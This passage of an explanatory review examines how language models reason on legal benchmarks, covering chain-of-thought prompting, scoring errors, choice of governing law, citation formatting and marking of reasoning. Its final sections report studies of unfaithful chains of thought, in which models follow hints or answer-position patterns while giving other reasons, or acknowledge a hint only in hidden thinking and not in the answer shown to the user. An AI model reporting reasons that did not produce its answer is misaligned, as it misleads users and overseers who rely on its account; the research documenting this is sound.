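| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9 | 27.7 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.6 | 34.2 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.4 | 26.1 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
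| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34.3 | 53.7 | 65.7 | 79.9 |
| Nemotron 9B | 20.3 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 54.4 |

Vaddi ran significance tests on one of the three samples, CaseHOLD. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly lowered the accuracy of seven models there, by between 8.8 points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 37.2 points (Qwen2.5-7B). It raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by 19.2 points and made no real difference to Nemotron's, which was near chance with or without it. Other studies had found that chain-of-thought prompting can lower accuracy, but seldom by this much on a task the models otherwise did well.

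### Unreadable answers, misread answers and wrong answers

Vaddi suggests that most of the models stop following the multiple-choice format while they write out their reasoning, and that Haiku's training helps it keep to it. If so, the scores may partly reflect answer formatting rather than skill at choosing holdings.

Answers that the scoring software could not read explain almost none of the drop. Averaged over the five kinds of prompt Vaddi tried, at most 0.5% of CaseHOLD answers were unreadable for any of the seven models that got worse. Even if all of these came from the chain-of-thought prompt, they would make up at most 2.5% of the answers to that prompt, and less than 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

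But the software could also extract the wrong answer. When a response contained several valid labels, the software took the first one, so a chain that rejected option A and then chose D could count as an answer of A. Vaddi also cut chains off at 512 tokens, so some may have stopped before the model gave its answer. If such a chain had already mentioned an option, the software could have recorded that letter without reporting an error.

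A rough calculation shows how much misreading would be needed to explain the results. If a chain doesn't change the model's judgment, and a misread answer is scored as correct one time in five by chance, the software would have to misread 38% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to lower its accuracy from 68.1% to 49.9%. It would have to misread 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which is high but not impossible if that model's chains usually discuss the options in order.

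Scoring rules can have effects of this size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three ways of extracting the answer from the same responses to GSM8K gave scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The software in *SLMJury* (2026) searches multiple-choice responses from the end, so that the final choice takes precedence over the letters of options the model considered earlier.

Arvin's experiment is a useful check. Arvin also told models to reason before choosing a holding, but had them end with "ANSWER:" and a letter. The software searched only for that ending and failed to find an answer in less than 1% of responses. Arvin's figures give an average accuracy of about 67.5% across eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. If those two had done as badly as they did with Vaddi's chain-of-thought prompt, the other six would have had to average about 75.5%. But the best of them, GPT-4o,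 had an F1 score of 0.744, which on this task is nearly the same as an accuracy of 74.4%. So at least one of the two models must have done better in Arvin's test, and probably much better, since some of the other six were small models too.

This makes misreading a likely cause of much of the drop, but it doesn't rule out worse judgment. Arvin's prompt differed in other ways, and Arvin's study has no direct-answer condition, so it can't show whether chains helped or hurt. Rescoring Vaddi's saved responses by the last answer each model gave, and excluding chains that the limit cut off, would show how much of the drop remains.

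Misread answers could also explain Haiku's improvement. Its 34.3% for direct answers is surprisingly low for a model that did well on ContractNLI. Haiku may have explained its choice before giving a letter even when the prompt asked only for the answer, and the software may then have picked up the wrong letter. If so, the gain came partly from a change in how Haiku formatted its answers.

### A rescue on ContractNLI

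Output format made chain-of-thought prompting look more effective than it was on ContractNLI. Average accuracy over the nine models rose from 57.0% to 65.5%, and Vaddi concludes that chain-of-thought prompting helps with tasks that require logical entailment. But more than half of that gain comes from Nemotron, which got only 10.1% right with direct prompting, far below guessing, because the software could not read many of its responses. The average gain is 4.0 points without Nemotron, and 2.5 points if Haiku, which also gave many unreadable answers on this task, is excluded too.

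Nemotron may have done much better with the chain-of-thought prompt simply because it could write a longer response. Direct answers were limited to 128 tokens, while chain-of-thought responses could use 512. A model that starts with an explanation regardless of the prompt could reach the 128-token limit before it gives an answer. Running the direct prompt with a 512-token limit would test this.

The strongest models in the comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-A3B, gained 1.0 and 1.7 points. These results give little reason to expect the instruction to help much when a model already answers in a readable form.

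### Scores in late 2026

The large drops on CaseHOLD probably don't carry over to the strongest current models. Most of these are reasoning models, and software can force the final answer into a fixed form. Demir (2026) did this in *Commit or Abstain?* with six language models on all 5,314 CaseHOLD questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2%, GPT-6 Luna 77.6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 75.2%. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.4%, almost the same as with Vaddi's direct prompt, so Vaddi's direct-prompt score for that model looks sound.

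Demir used the lowest reasoning setting that each newer model offers, so the study doesn't show what longer reasoning would add. Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of text. One of them, Perplexity's pplx-decider, scored 88.1%, which shows that a system can do well on CaseHOLD without writing anything.

Some of these models can also recall the cases. When Demir gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the citation without the surrounding passage, the model still chose the right holding 74% of the time. But replacing the case names and citations with invented ones lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points, so its accuracy does not depend on recognising the case.

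Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested newer models on ContractNLI, giving them whole contracts and 17 statements about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2%, GPT-5.6 Terra 82.6% and GPT-6 Astra 81.8%, differences small enough to be chance. Two small Qwen models, with thinking on, scored 74.2% and 79.2%. The smaller one ran out of tokens before giving any answers on six contracts, and the larger on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues calculated that even if all the missing answers had been right, the two would have scored only 79.1% and 80.0%. Most of their errors were therefore wrong judgments in finished answers.

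In a separate experiment on other contracts, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared different settings for the same two Qwen models. The settings that used more computation raised both models' average accuracy, but thinking, sampling and the token limit all changed together, so thinking may not account for the whole gain. It is still unclear whether longer reasoning would improve or worsen a strong model's choice of holding.

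CaseHOLD also always includes the right holding among the options, which a lawyer doing research cannot count on. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong holding 38% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 86% of the time. Jev, the most cautious decision model, chose one 30% of the time, but it also rejected all the options in 26% of the questions that did include the right holding.

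## Amended statutes and a citation manual: finding the rule that governs

A lawyer has to find the governing rule before applying it, and with statutes this can mean choosing between an old version and a new one. A chain of thought that starts from the wrong version can match the facts to every element and still reach the wrong result. Using the wrong version is a bigger mistake than GPT-3's in the stepmother case, where the model cited the wrong paragraph of the right statute.

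### When the law changes

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Courts still decide disputes about earlier events, so they need principles for choosing between the old law and the Code. These appear in the Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022), a Chinese-German edition of rules that the court issued in December 2020:

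- The old law governs disputes that arise from events before 2021. The Code governs disputes that arise from later events and, in general, from events that began earlier and continued into 2021.
- The Code governs earlier events anyway if it better protects people's lawful rights and interests, social and economic order, and "core socialist values".
- If the old law had no rule on a point, a court may use the Code's rule, unless this would clearly reduce a party's rights, add to a party's duties or defeat reasonable expectations.
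- If the old law had only a general principle, it still governs, but the court may use the Code's more specific provisions to explain its decision.

Lawyers call the basic principle, that new law does not apply to old events, *non-retroactivity*.

Suppose Chen guarantees a loan to a friend's company in 2016, and the contract doesn't specify the type of guarantee. The loan falls due in November 2020, the company doesn't pay, and the lender demands the money from Chen in December. When the case reaches court in 2023, Chen argues that the lender must pursue the company first.

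Under Article 19 of *The Guarantee Law of the Peoples Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 1995), a guarantor with such a contract is jointly liable with the debtor, so the lender can go straight to Chen. Article 686 of the Code reversed this. A guarantor can now refuse to pay until a court or arbitrator has ruled on the loan and enforcement against the debtor's property has failed, according to the legal news site Conventus Law (2020).

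The contract, the missed payment and the demand all came before 2021, so the old law is the starting point, and Chen loses under it. Chen could reply that the Code protects guarantors better, but it does so by taking away a right the lender had when the contract was made, so the exception fits poorly. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the Chinese text lists the exception's three conditions without an "and" or "or" between them.

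Dates alone do not always determine which law governs. The Code lets nieces and nephews inherit in place of a parent who died first, which the old succession law did not. The Supreme People's Court applies the new rule even to deaths before 2021 if nobody else inherits, unless the estate had already been divided when the Code took effect. If a contract began before 2021 and continued after the year started, the old law governs disputes about performance before 2021, and the Code governs disputes about later performance.

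### Old cases and new cases

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the right version of the law, using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half. The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and names the provisions that apply. The basic prompt does not mention that the law has changed.

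The score is the number of provisions for which the model cites the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court cites. Suppose the court cites the old rules on contracts and guarantees, and the model cites the old rule on guarantees but the Code's rule on contracts. The model gets one of the two provisions right, so the score is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues ran nine models on samples of 100 cases from each half and repeated this with four different samples. With reasoning on, usually at a high setting, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on the new-law cases, but all scored below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where the old law governed.

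More reasoning had no consistent effect on the old-law cases. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 in its ordinary version and only 0.020 in its thinking version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.014 at maximum effort and never more than 0.026.

Qwen3-30B had the best old-law score in the main experiment, 0.292, but this may not reflect better judgment. A model that always cited the old statutes would do well on these cases even if it ignored the dates. Huang and colleagues give no new-law score for the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, so it is unclear whether the model used the dates or just tended to cite older statutes.

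Huang and colleagues do report both scores for several newer models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | maximum | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 0.029 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | extra high | 0.360 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0.124 | 0.788 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low | 0.406 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | maximum | 0.329 | 0.743 |
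| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 0.314 | 0.703 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 0.323 | 0.717 |

A little reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score by 0.28 but lowered its new-law score by 0.10. GPT-5.6 Luna's old-law score rose by 0.33 and its new-law score fell by 0.19. So part of the improvement probably came from citing the old law more often, even when the Code governed. Reasoning still helped both models on balance, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better at maximum effort than at low effort.

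### A reminder about timing

The models seemed to have learned the relevant law. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, they answered correctly at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the court's transitional rules. But in those questions, the models were told when the relevant events happened and asked directly which law applies. In a real case, the model has to recognize that timing matters and work out which event is decisive.

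Legal experts then wrote two hints to add to the prompt. The weak hint tells the model to pay attention to when events happened, when laws have effect and whether they are retroactive, but gives no rule for choosing. The strong hint adds the principle of non-retroactivity and its main exceptions. These are the scores on old-law cases:

| Model | Reasoning | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
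| GPT-5.4 | none | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.4 | low | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-80B | ordinary version | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-80B | thinking version | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-30B | ordinary version | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-30B | thinking version | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
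| Claude Opus 4.6 | maximum | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

For most of these models, the hint and the reasoning each had little effect alone but a large effect when combined. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.092 with reasoning alone, 0.080 with the strong hint alone and 0.436 with both. This suggests that reasoning models can often work out which version governs but don't check unless the prompt raises the issue. The results with the weak hint are better evidence for this, because that hint contains no legal rule for the model to copy.

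However, Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. The strong hint is an instruction to check specifically whether the old law applies, and even the weak one might make a model cite old law more often whether or not it applies. Testing the hints on new-law cases would show how much of the gain reflects better judgment. The models also still made many errors with the hints. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only slightly, and the best score in the table, 0.512, is well below the models' scores on new-law cases.

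Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of how the hints changed the chains themselves. They ran four open models on their own machines and measured *entropy* wherever the chain named a law or discussed when one applied. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. With the strong hint, Qwen3-30B's average entropy at these points rose from 0.315 to 0.462, and its score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that the hint makes the model reconsider a choice it would otherwise treat as settled. But a hint about retroactivity also changes what the model writes about, so the two averages cover different passages.

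### LexKairos: when the question supplies the date

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law, such as ordering the events of a case or deciding whether a deadline had passed. It compared direct answers with thinking mode in models that have one, and with the prompt "Let's think step by step" in two models that don't. The table shows how accuracy changed overall and on two tasks about versions of statutes. In one, the model must name the version in force on a given date. In the other, it must say whether a given version was in force on a given date.

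| Model | Reasoning added by | Overall | Name the version | Was it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | thinking mode | 77.5 → 82.8 | 60.0 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | thinking mode | 76.7 → 84.6 | 59.5 → 60.6 | 64.2 → 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | thinking mode | 67.1 → 79.9 | 45.6 → 57.7 | 60.8 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | thinking mode | 55.5 → 69.8 | 40.0 → 37.4 | 49.2 → 78.9 |
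| LegalOne-8B | thinking mode | 35.3 → 73.0 | 24.6 → 47.1 | 54.8 → 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt | 28.1 → 31.6 | 12.8 → 4.2 | 53.5 → 45.2 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | prompt | 41.1 → 38.2 | 10.6 → 14.2 | 50.2 → 45.0 |

Thinking mode raised every overall score, while the chain-of-thought prompt helped one model slightly and hurt the other. These results don't show that trained reasoning works better than prompted reasoning in the same model, because the two models given the prompt were also small, and either older or specialised.

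Thinking raised scores on the yes-or-no task by about 24 to 32 points. For that task, a model can recall when a version took effect and when another replaced it, then compare those dates with the one in the question. To name the version, it has to produce the exact official label, such as "(2009 Amendment)". On average, 85% of the errors on the naming task had the right statute but the wrong label or none. With thinking, GPT-5.4 omitted fewer labels but added more false ones to statutes still in their original version. A longer chain gives a model more chances to use a date it recalls, but it can't supply a label the model is unable to recall.

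Both tasks also specify which date matters. That may be one reason GPT-5.4 with thinking got 91% of the yes-or-no questions right but scored only 0.237 on old-law cases in Huang and colleagues' study, where it had to identify the timing issue itself.

For the two tasks about legal deadlines, Li, Feng and colleagues wrote prompts with legal experts that tell the model to first establish the dates of the key events and choose the applicable version of the law, and only then work out the deadline. With Qwen3.5-9B, these prompts did about as well as thinking mode, with outputs 70% shorter on one task and 35% shorter on the other. Thinking mode was at a disadvantage because it hit the 8,000-token limit before answering in more than a fifth of the cases. The prompts also explain how to calculate each deadline, so choosing the version first may account for only part of their success.

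### The Bluebook

*The Bluebook*, the standard American manual of legal citation, has more than 500 pages of rules that leave little to interpret. For example, when "e.g." follows another introductory word such as "see", the comma before it is in italics and the comma after it is not. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave models all the details of a source and asked for the citation. The prompt specified whether the citation was for a court document or a law review article, which follow different conventions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key, including typeface, apart from trivial differences such as extra spaces.

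The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with four methods. The average weights types of source by how often they appear in law review footnotes.

| Method | Court documents | Law review articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 66.3 | 18.1 | 42.2 |
| Medium reasoning | 69.7 | 25.3 | 47.5 |
| Rules in the prompt, no reasoning | 79.2 | 47.1 | 63.1 |
| Model extracts details, program formats them | 84.0 | 73.8 | 78.9 |

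Reasoning raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 47.5%, and from 18.1% to 25.3% on the harder law review citations. Most of the errors it fixed were in typeface, such as missing italics or small capitals, but many typeface errors remained. If the scoring ignored typeface, the reasoning model's law review accuracy would be 64.5%, so about 39% of these citations were wrong only in their typeface and about 36% had some other error.

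Some of those typeface errors probably came from one repeated mistake. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 76% of basic case citations right for court documents but none for law review articles. Other errors by the models Dahl and Martínez tested could mislead a reader. One citation attributed a 1909 Kentucky decision to "Ct. App.", the abbreviation for an intermediate court, but Kentucky's Court of Appeals was the state's highest court until 1976. Here too, the right form depended on the date.

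Exact matching is a strict test because each formatting decision in a citation is another chance for error, and a single error makes the match fail. Errors also accumulate over the elements of a legal rule, but a conclusion can still be right despite a mistake about one element.

The low scores without the rules also reflect gaps in the model's memory. Supplying the relevant parts of the manual, between 17,000 and 67,000 tokens, raised average accuracy by 21 points, four times as much as reasoning did. The model still got more than a third of the citations wrong, and adding reasoning brought only a modest further gain. Accuracy on some tasks hardly changed. For citations to electronic versions of statutes, which must record how up to date the database was, it stayed at 10.5%.

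In the best method, the model identified the type of source and filled in fields such as the court, volume and year, and a program applied the formatting rules. When the fields were correct, the program correctly formatted every citation in the benchmark and 98.2% of 228 new ones. Average accuracy across six models rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 22.7% to 77.0%, which suggests that it could read the sources well enough but could not apply all the formatting rules reliably. The tax experiments with the experts' Prolog statutes divided the work in much the same way.

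Dahl and Martínez also entered a reasoning model (o3 for four exams, GPT-5 for one) in the citation exams that five American law reviews used in 2025 to help select student editors. At four schools, the model scored below every successful candidate, and at the fifth it beat only one. Among all applicants, it ranked 131st of 291 at one school, 44th of 85 at another, and last of 119 at a third. The exams included some ordinary proofreading, which the model did well, so these ranks probably overstate its citation skills.

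### Different failures, different remedies

In the old-law cases, a short reminder about timing raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.082 to 0.444 at low reasoning effort. The Bluebook prompts already specified which set of conventions applied, so a similar reminder would have added little. The model still had to recall and apply many small rules without error, which a program can do far more reliably than a longer chain of thought.

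But a program that applies rules exactly would not, by itself, protect the lender in Chen's case. If the model chose the Code, the program would apply Article 686 as exactly as it would have applied Article 19, and Chen would win. A programmer could add a rule that selects the version by date, which would give the right starting point here. Programming a test for when the Code "better protects" somebody's lawful interests would be much harder.

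## Civil procedure questions and human rights judgments: marking the reasoning itself

A right answer was good evidence of sound reasoning in school arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence in legal tests with only a few possible answers. Bad reasons also do more harm in law, because they are part of the decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites an account of the right to a fair hearing that includes a reasoned decision addressing both sides' arguments. If a judge rejected Maria's deposit claim because she never gave notice, the result would be right but the reason would be wrong, since she did give notice. The next tenant to rely on that judgment would then prepare the wrong evidence.

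Marking a model's steps against an expert's solution tests only whether the reasoning is good, meaning that the steps are true and support the conclusion. It doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that those steps are what led the model to its answer. GPT-3's chain about the stepmother was bad reasoning, but it may have been a faithful record of how the model went wrong.

### Civil procedure, step by step

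Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, used 175 multiple-choice questions from an American study guide to civil procedure. Each question comes with an explanation of the relevant rules, so the model doesn't have to recall them, and with an expert's answer. The researchers told five models to reason step by step, without giving them solved examples. They assessed the quality of the reasoning, but can't show whether it improved the answers because they did not test the models without it.

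One question asks where Marla is domiciled, which depends on where she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely. She is in Denver for a two-year training program but isn't sure she wants to be a stylist. She may stay in Denver to work if she likes the program, or quit and look for other work there if she doesn't. Many models answer Montana, because the program lasts only two years. The right answer is Colorado, because "indefinitely" requires only that she have no definite plan to leave.

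Mishra and colleagues sorted the errors in individual steps, which they call premises, into three kinds:

- *Misinterpretation*: the step misreads or leaves out part of the rules, the facts or the question, or applies a rule wrongly or incompletely.
- *Irrelevant premise*: the step may be true but isn't needed for the answer.
- *Factual hallucination*: the step contradicts the facts of the case or invents some.

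They labelled each conclusion by whether the chosen option was right and by the premises behind it. Both right and wrong conclusions can follow from false or incomplete premises. A model can also pick the right letter but misstate what that option says.

Each chain gets two scores. *Soundness* is the share of its premises that are error-free. *Correctness* is 1 if every premise is error-free and the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. A chain with four error-free premises, one with an error, and the right answer scores 0.8 for soundness and 0 for correctness. The table gives average scores over the 175 questions as percentages, with GPT-4o as the marker. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

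| Model | Soundness | Right answer | Correct throughout | Right answers with a flawed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 37.1 | 13.1 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.3 | 45.1 | 13.7 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 21.7 | 48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 73.7 | 44.5 | 40 |

On these figures, even the best model reached two fifths of its correct answers through a reasoning chain with at least one error. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models rely on superficial patterns instead of genuine reasoning. That interpretation depends on the marker's accuracy, which should be checked first.

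### How reliable is the marker?

Marking one chain by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, so the student annotators marked only 120 chains, from four models on the same 30 questions. They found 115 misinterpretations among 537 steps, but only eight hallucinations and eight irrelevant premises. With the rules supplied, the models seldom invented anything. "Misinterpretation" is a very broad category, though, and does not distinguish misreading a rule from matching a fact to the wrong element.

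GPT-4o caught 115 of the 132 steps that the annotators had marked as wrong (87%) and passed 361 of the 405 that they had marked as sound (89%). But a marker's errors accumulate over the steps of a chain, as a model's do over the elements of a rule. If false alarms were independent, GPT-4o would pass a flawless five-step chain only about 56% of the time. In practice they cluster, and GPT-4o passed 28 of the 36 chains in the comparison that the annotators considered flawless (78%).

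The human annotators therefore found flawed chains less often than GPT-4o did. For the four models that both marked, GPT-4o's marks imply that 54% of right answers had a flawed chain, while the annotators' marks imply 27% to 31%, depending on which of two slightly inconsistent tables one uses. The human estimate is rough because the sample contains only about 50 right answers. It is still far above the rate in school arithmetic, where at most two of the 50 right answers that Wei and colleagues read had faulty reasoning. It also supports the main finding that a right answer to these questions is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

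One of GPT-4o's marks on Marla's question is doubtful. The chain described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous", described her plans correctly and reached the right answer, Colorado. GPT-4o marked the step about ambiguity as a misinterpretation, so the chain counted as a right conclusion from false premises. But Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they explain the right answer.

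The results depend heavily on which model does the marking. When Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the marker, with the same prompts, it passed only 21% of the sound steps in Mistral's chains.

### Telling the model about its usual mistakes

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether defining the common errors in the prompt would prevent them. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, adding the definitions raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 63.3% to 64.5%. Across four prompting methods, Llama gained between 1.7 and 4.0 points, while Gemini improved with two methods and got worse with the other two.

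Even the largest gain is seven questions. The study's baselines vary by more than that. GPT-4o scored 73.7% in the main experiment and 82.6% in an appendix with the same kind of prompt. A definition of misinterpretation also gives the model little to act on, because it doesn't identify which word of which rule the model is about to misread.

### What a proportionality judgment asks for

Marla's question has a definite answer once the reader understands "indefinitely". Human rights law often has no such answer. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights works through four steps:

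1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in domestic law?
3. Did it pursue one of the legitimate aims that Article 10 lists, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

The fourth step calls for a judgment of proportionality. The Court asks whether there was a pressing social need, whether the authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons, and whether the restriction went further than its aim justified. It also leaves national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation. There is no formula for weighing inconvenience to a prison against loss to a prisoner.

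In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, decided in April 2025, a prisoner's wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them because of their format, without discussing their content. The Court found no violation, although the prison's decision looks disproportionate. It reasoned that printouts, unlike books checked by a publisher, reach a prison unchecked and could carry hidden messages, and that inspecting large numbers of them would overwhelm the staff. Prisoners also had other ways to get reading material.

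### GPT-5.4 forecasts the Court

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 Article 10 cases published from April 2025 onwards and asked GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, to write an assessment of each and predict the outcome. The model received the Court's summary of the facts and domestic law, and a list of the precedents the Court cited. The researchers compared three prompts. The basic one did not describe how to reason. The second set out the four steps, as written by a legal expert. For the third, the model first read the Court's guide to Article 10, derived a procedure from it and applied that procedure.

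Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's reasoning and scored the thoroughness of each step from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same. The results cover 22 of the cases.

| Prompt | Steps present, according to students | Thoroughness, students | Thoroughness, models | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
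| Basic | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 of 22 |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 of 22 |
| Steps derived from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 of 22 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | – | 17 of 22 |

GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the four steps even when the prompt did not ask for them. The expert's prompt produced the most thorough assessments, perhaps partly because it listed the four steps that the markers were scoring. That prompt did not improve the forecasts, which were no better than always predicting a violation. However, the sample included only five cases in which the Court found no violation, too few to show much about whether a prompt improves forecasts.

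As printed, the last instruction in the expert's prompt is reversed and tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary. A model that followed it would have got most cases wrong, so either the researchers ran a corrected version or GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction.

The students found the most serious shortcomings in the proportionality step, where the law is least mechanical. In *Tergek*, the assessment from the basic prompt called the prison's decision a near-automatic ban on a type of material and predicted a violation. The facts supplied to the model included a ruling by Turkey's Constitutional Court that inspecting photocopies would place an unreasonable burden on prisons. The assessment did not discuss that point, which became central to the European Court's reasoning. Its steps were in the right order and its references to the facts were real, but it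 left out the main consideration on one side of the balance.

### Do the markers agree?

The students gave scores within one point of each other 87% of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement because nearly all their scores were 4 or 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.09 for thoroughness. The three models agreed with one another more, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

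Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but cannot replace human markers. The first part is well supported. The second is harder to establish, because the students' scores are so noisy that even an ideal marker would not match them closely. If 0.09 is treated as the reliability *r* of one student's score, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three gives

> 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*) = 0.27 / 1.18 ≈ 0.23

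and the highest correlation that a perfect marker could expect is the square root of that, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is not so far below it. Both groups also ranked the three prompts in the same order.

The noise also weakens the study's conclusion that accuracy does not indicate the quality of reasoning. Raina and colleagues base this on thoroughness having almost no correlation with predicting the right outcome (0.08). With unreliable scores and only about a dozen wrong predictions among the 60 marked assessments, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

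The students marked only the final assessment. Before writing it, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI does not release that text. Even a perfect mark would not show that the reasons given in the assessment produced the prediction.

### Testing whether a chain is faithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation as one that correctly describes the causes of the model's answer, though it need not describe every internal computation. Each stated step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, and the chain must not omit any important cause. They also require the reasoning to be logically sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and that a faithful chain would then contain the bad reasoning, so it is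 clearer to leave soundness out of the definition.

In the most common test of faithfulness, an experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added that points to one answer, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain should mention it. The score is the share of these switches in which the chain mentions the hint.

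Barez and colleagues review the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their chains gave other reasons for the answer and never mentioned the pattern. In tests from 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Another study that year found rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's two rates differ by 20 points, so a rate measured with one set of hints may not hold for another.

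The choice of classifier also adds uncertainty to the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models from several developers, found a faithfulness rate of 69.7% when one classifier judged whether the chains acknowledged the hints, and 82.6% with another. It also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their thinking text but not in the answer shown to the user. A client who reads only the final legal memo would miss that acknowledgment.

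In a second kind of test, the experimenter deletes a step from the chain, or replaces it with a false one, and lets the model continue. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted, so it did not need that step. The results can be hard to interpret because a model may have several ways to reach an answer, and removing one leaves the others. If the answer does change, the cause may be that the edited text looks unlike anything the model would write.

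Researchers can also test a model's legal reasoning by editing the facts of a case instead of the chain of thought. *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, had legal collaborators change one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug, so that the outcome should change. The study also shows how training can produce unfaithful reasons. One model was given the real judgments and wrote explanations for another model to learn from. Without further constraints, it reasoned backwards from the verdict. When a prompt forced it to reason from the facts to the verdict, the trained model's decisions became more responsive to the edits.

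*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) asked seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then replaced that authority with another. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their responses. Replacing it changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of cases on two sets of court decisions, but in at most 22% on CaseHOLD. Because two authorities can support the same result, an unchanged verdict is suspicious only if the new authority requires a different one.

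### Should anyone read a chain as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues think a chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain what a model is really doing, and they found that treating it as an explanation is a common mistake. In a sample of 1,000 papers about chains of thought, about 22% had methods or safety claims that depended on this mistake. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

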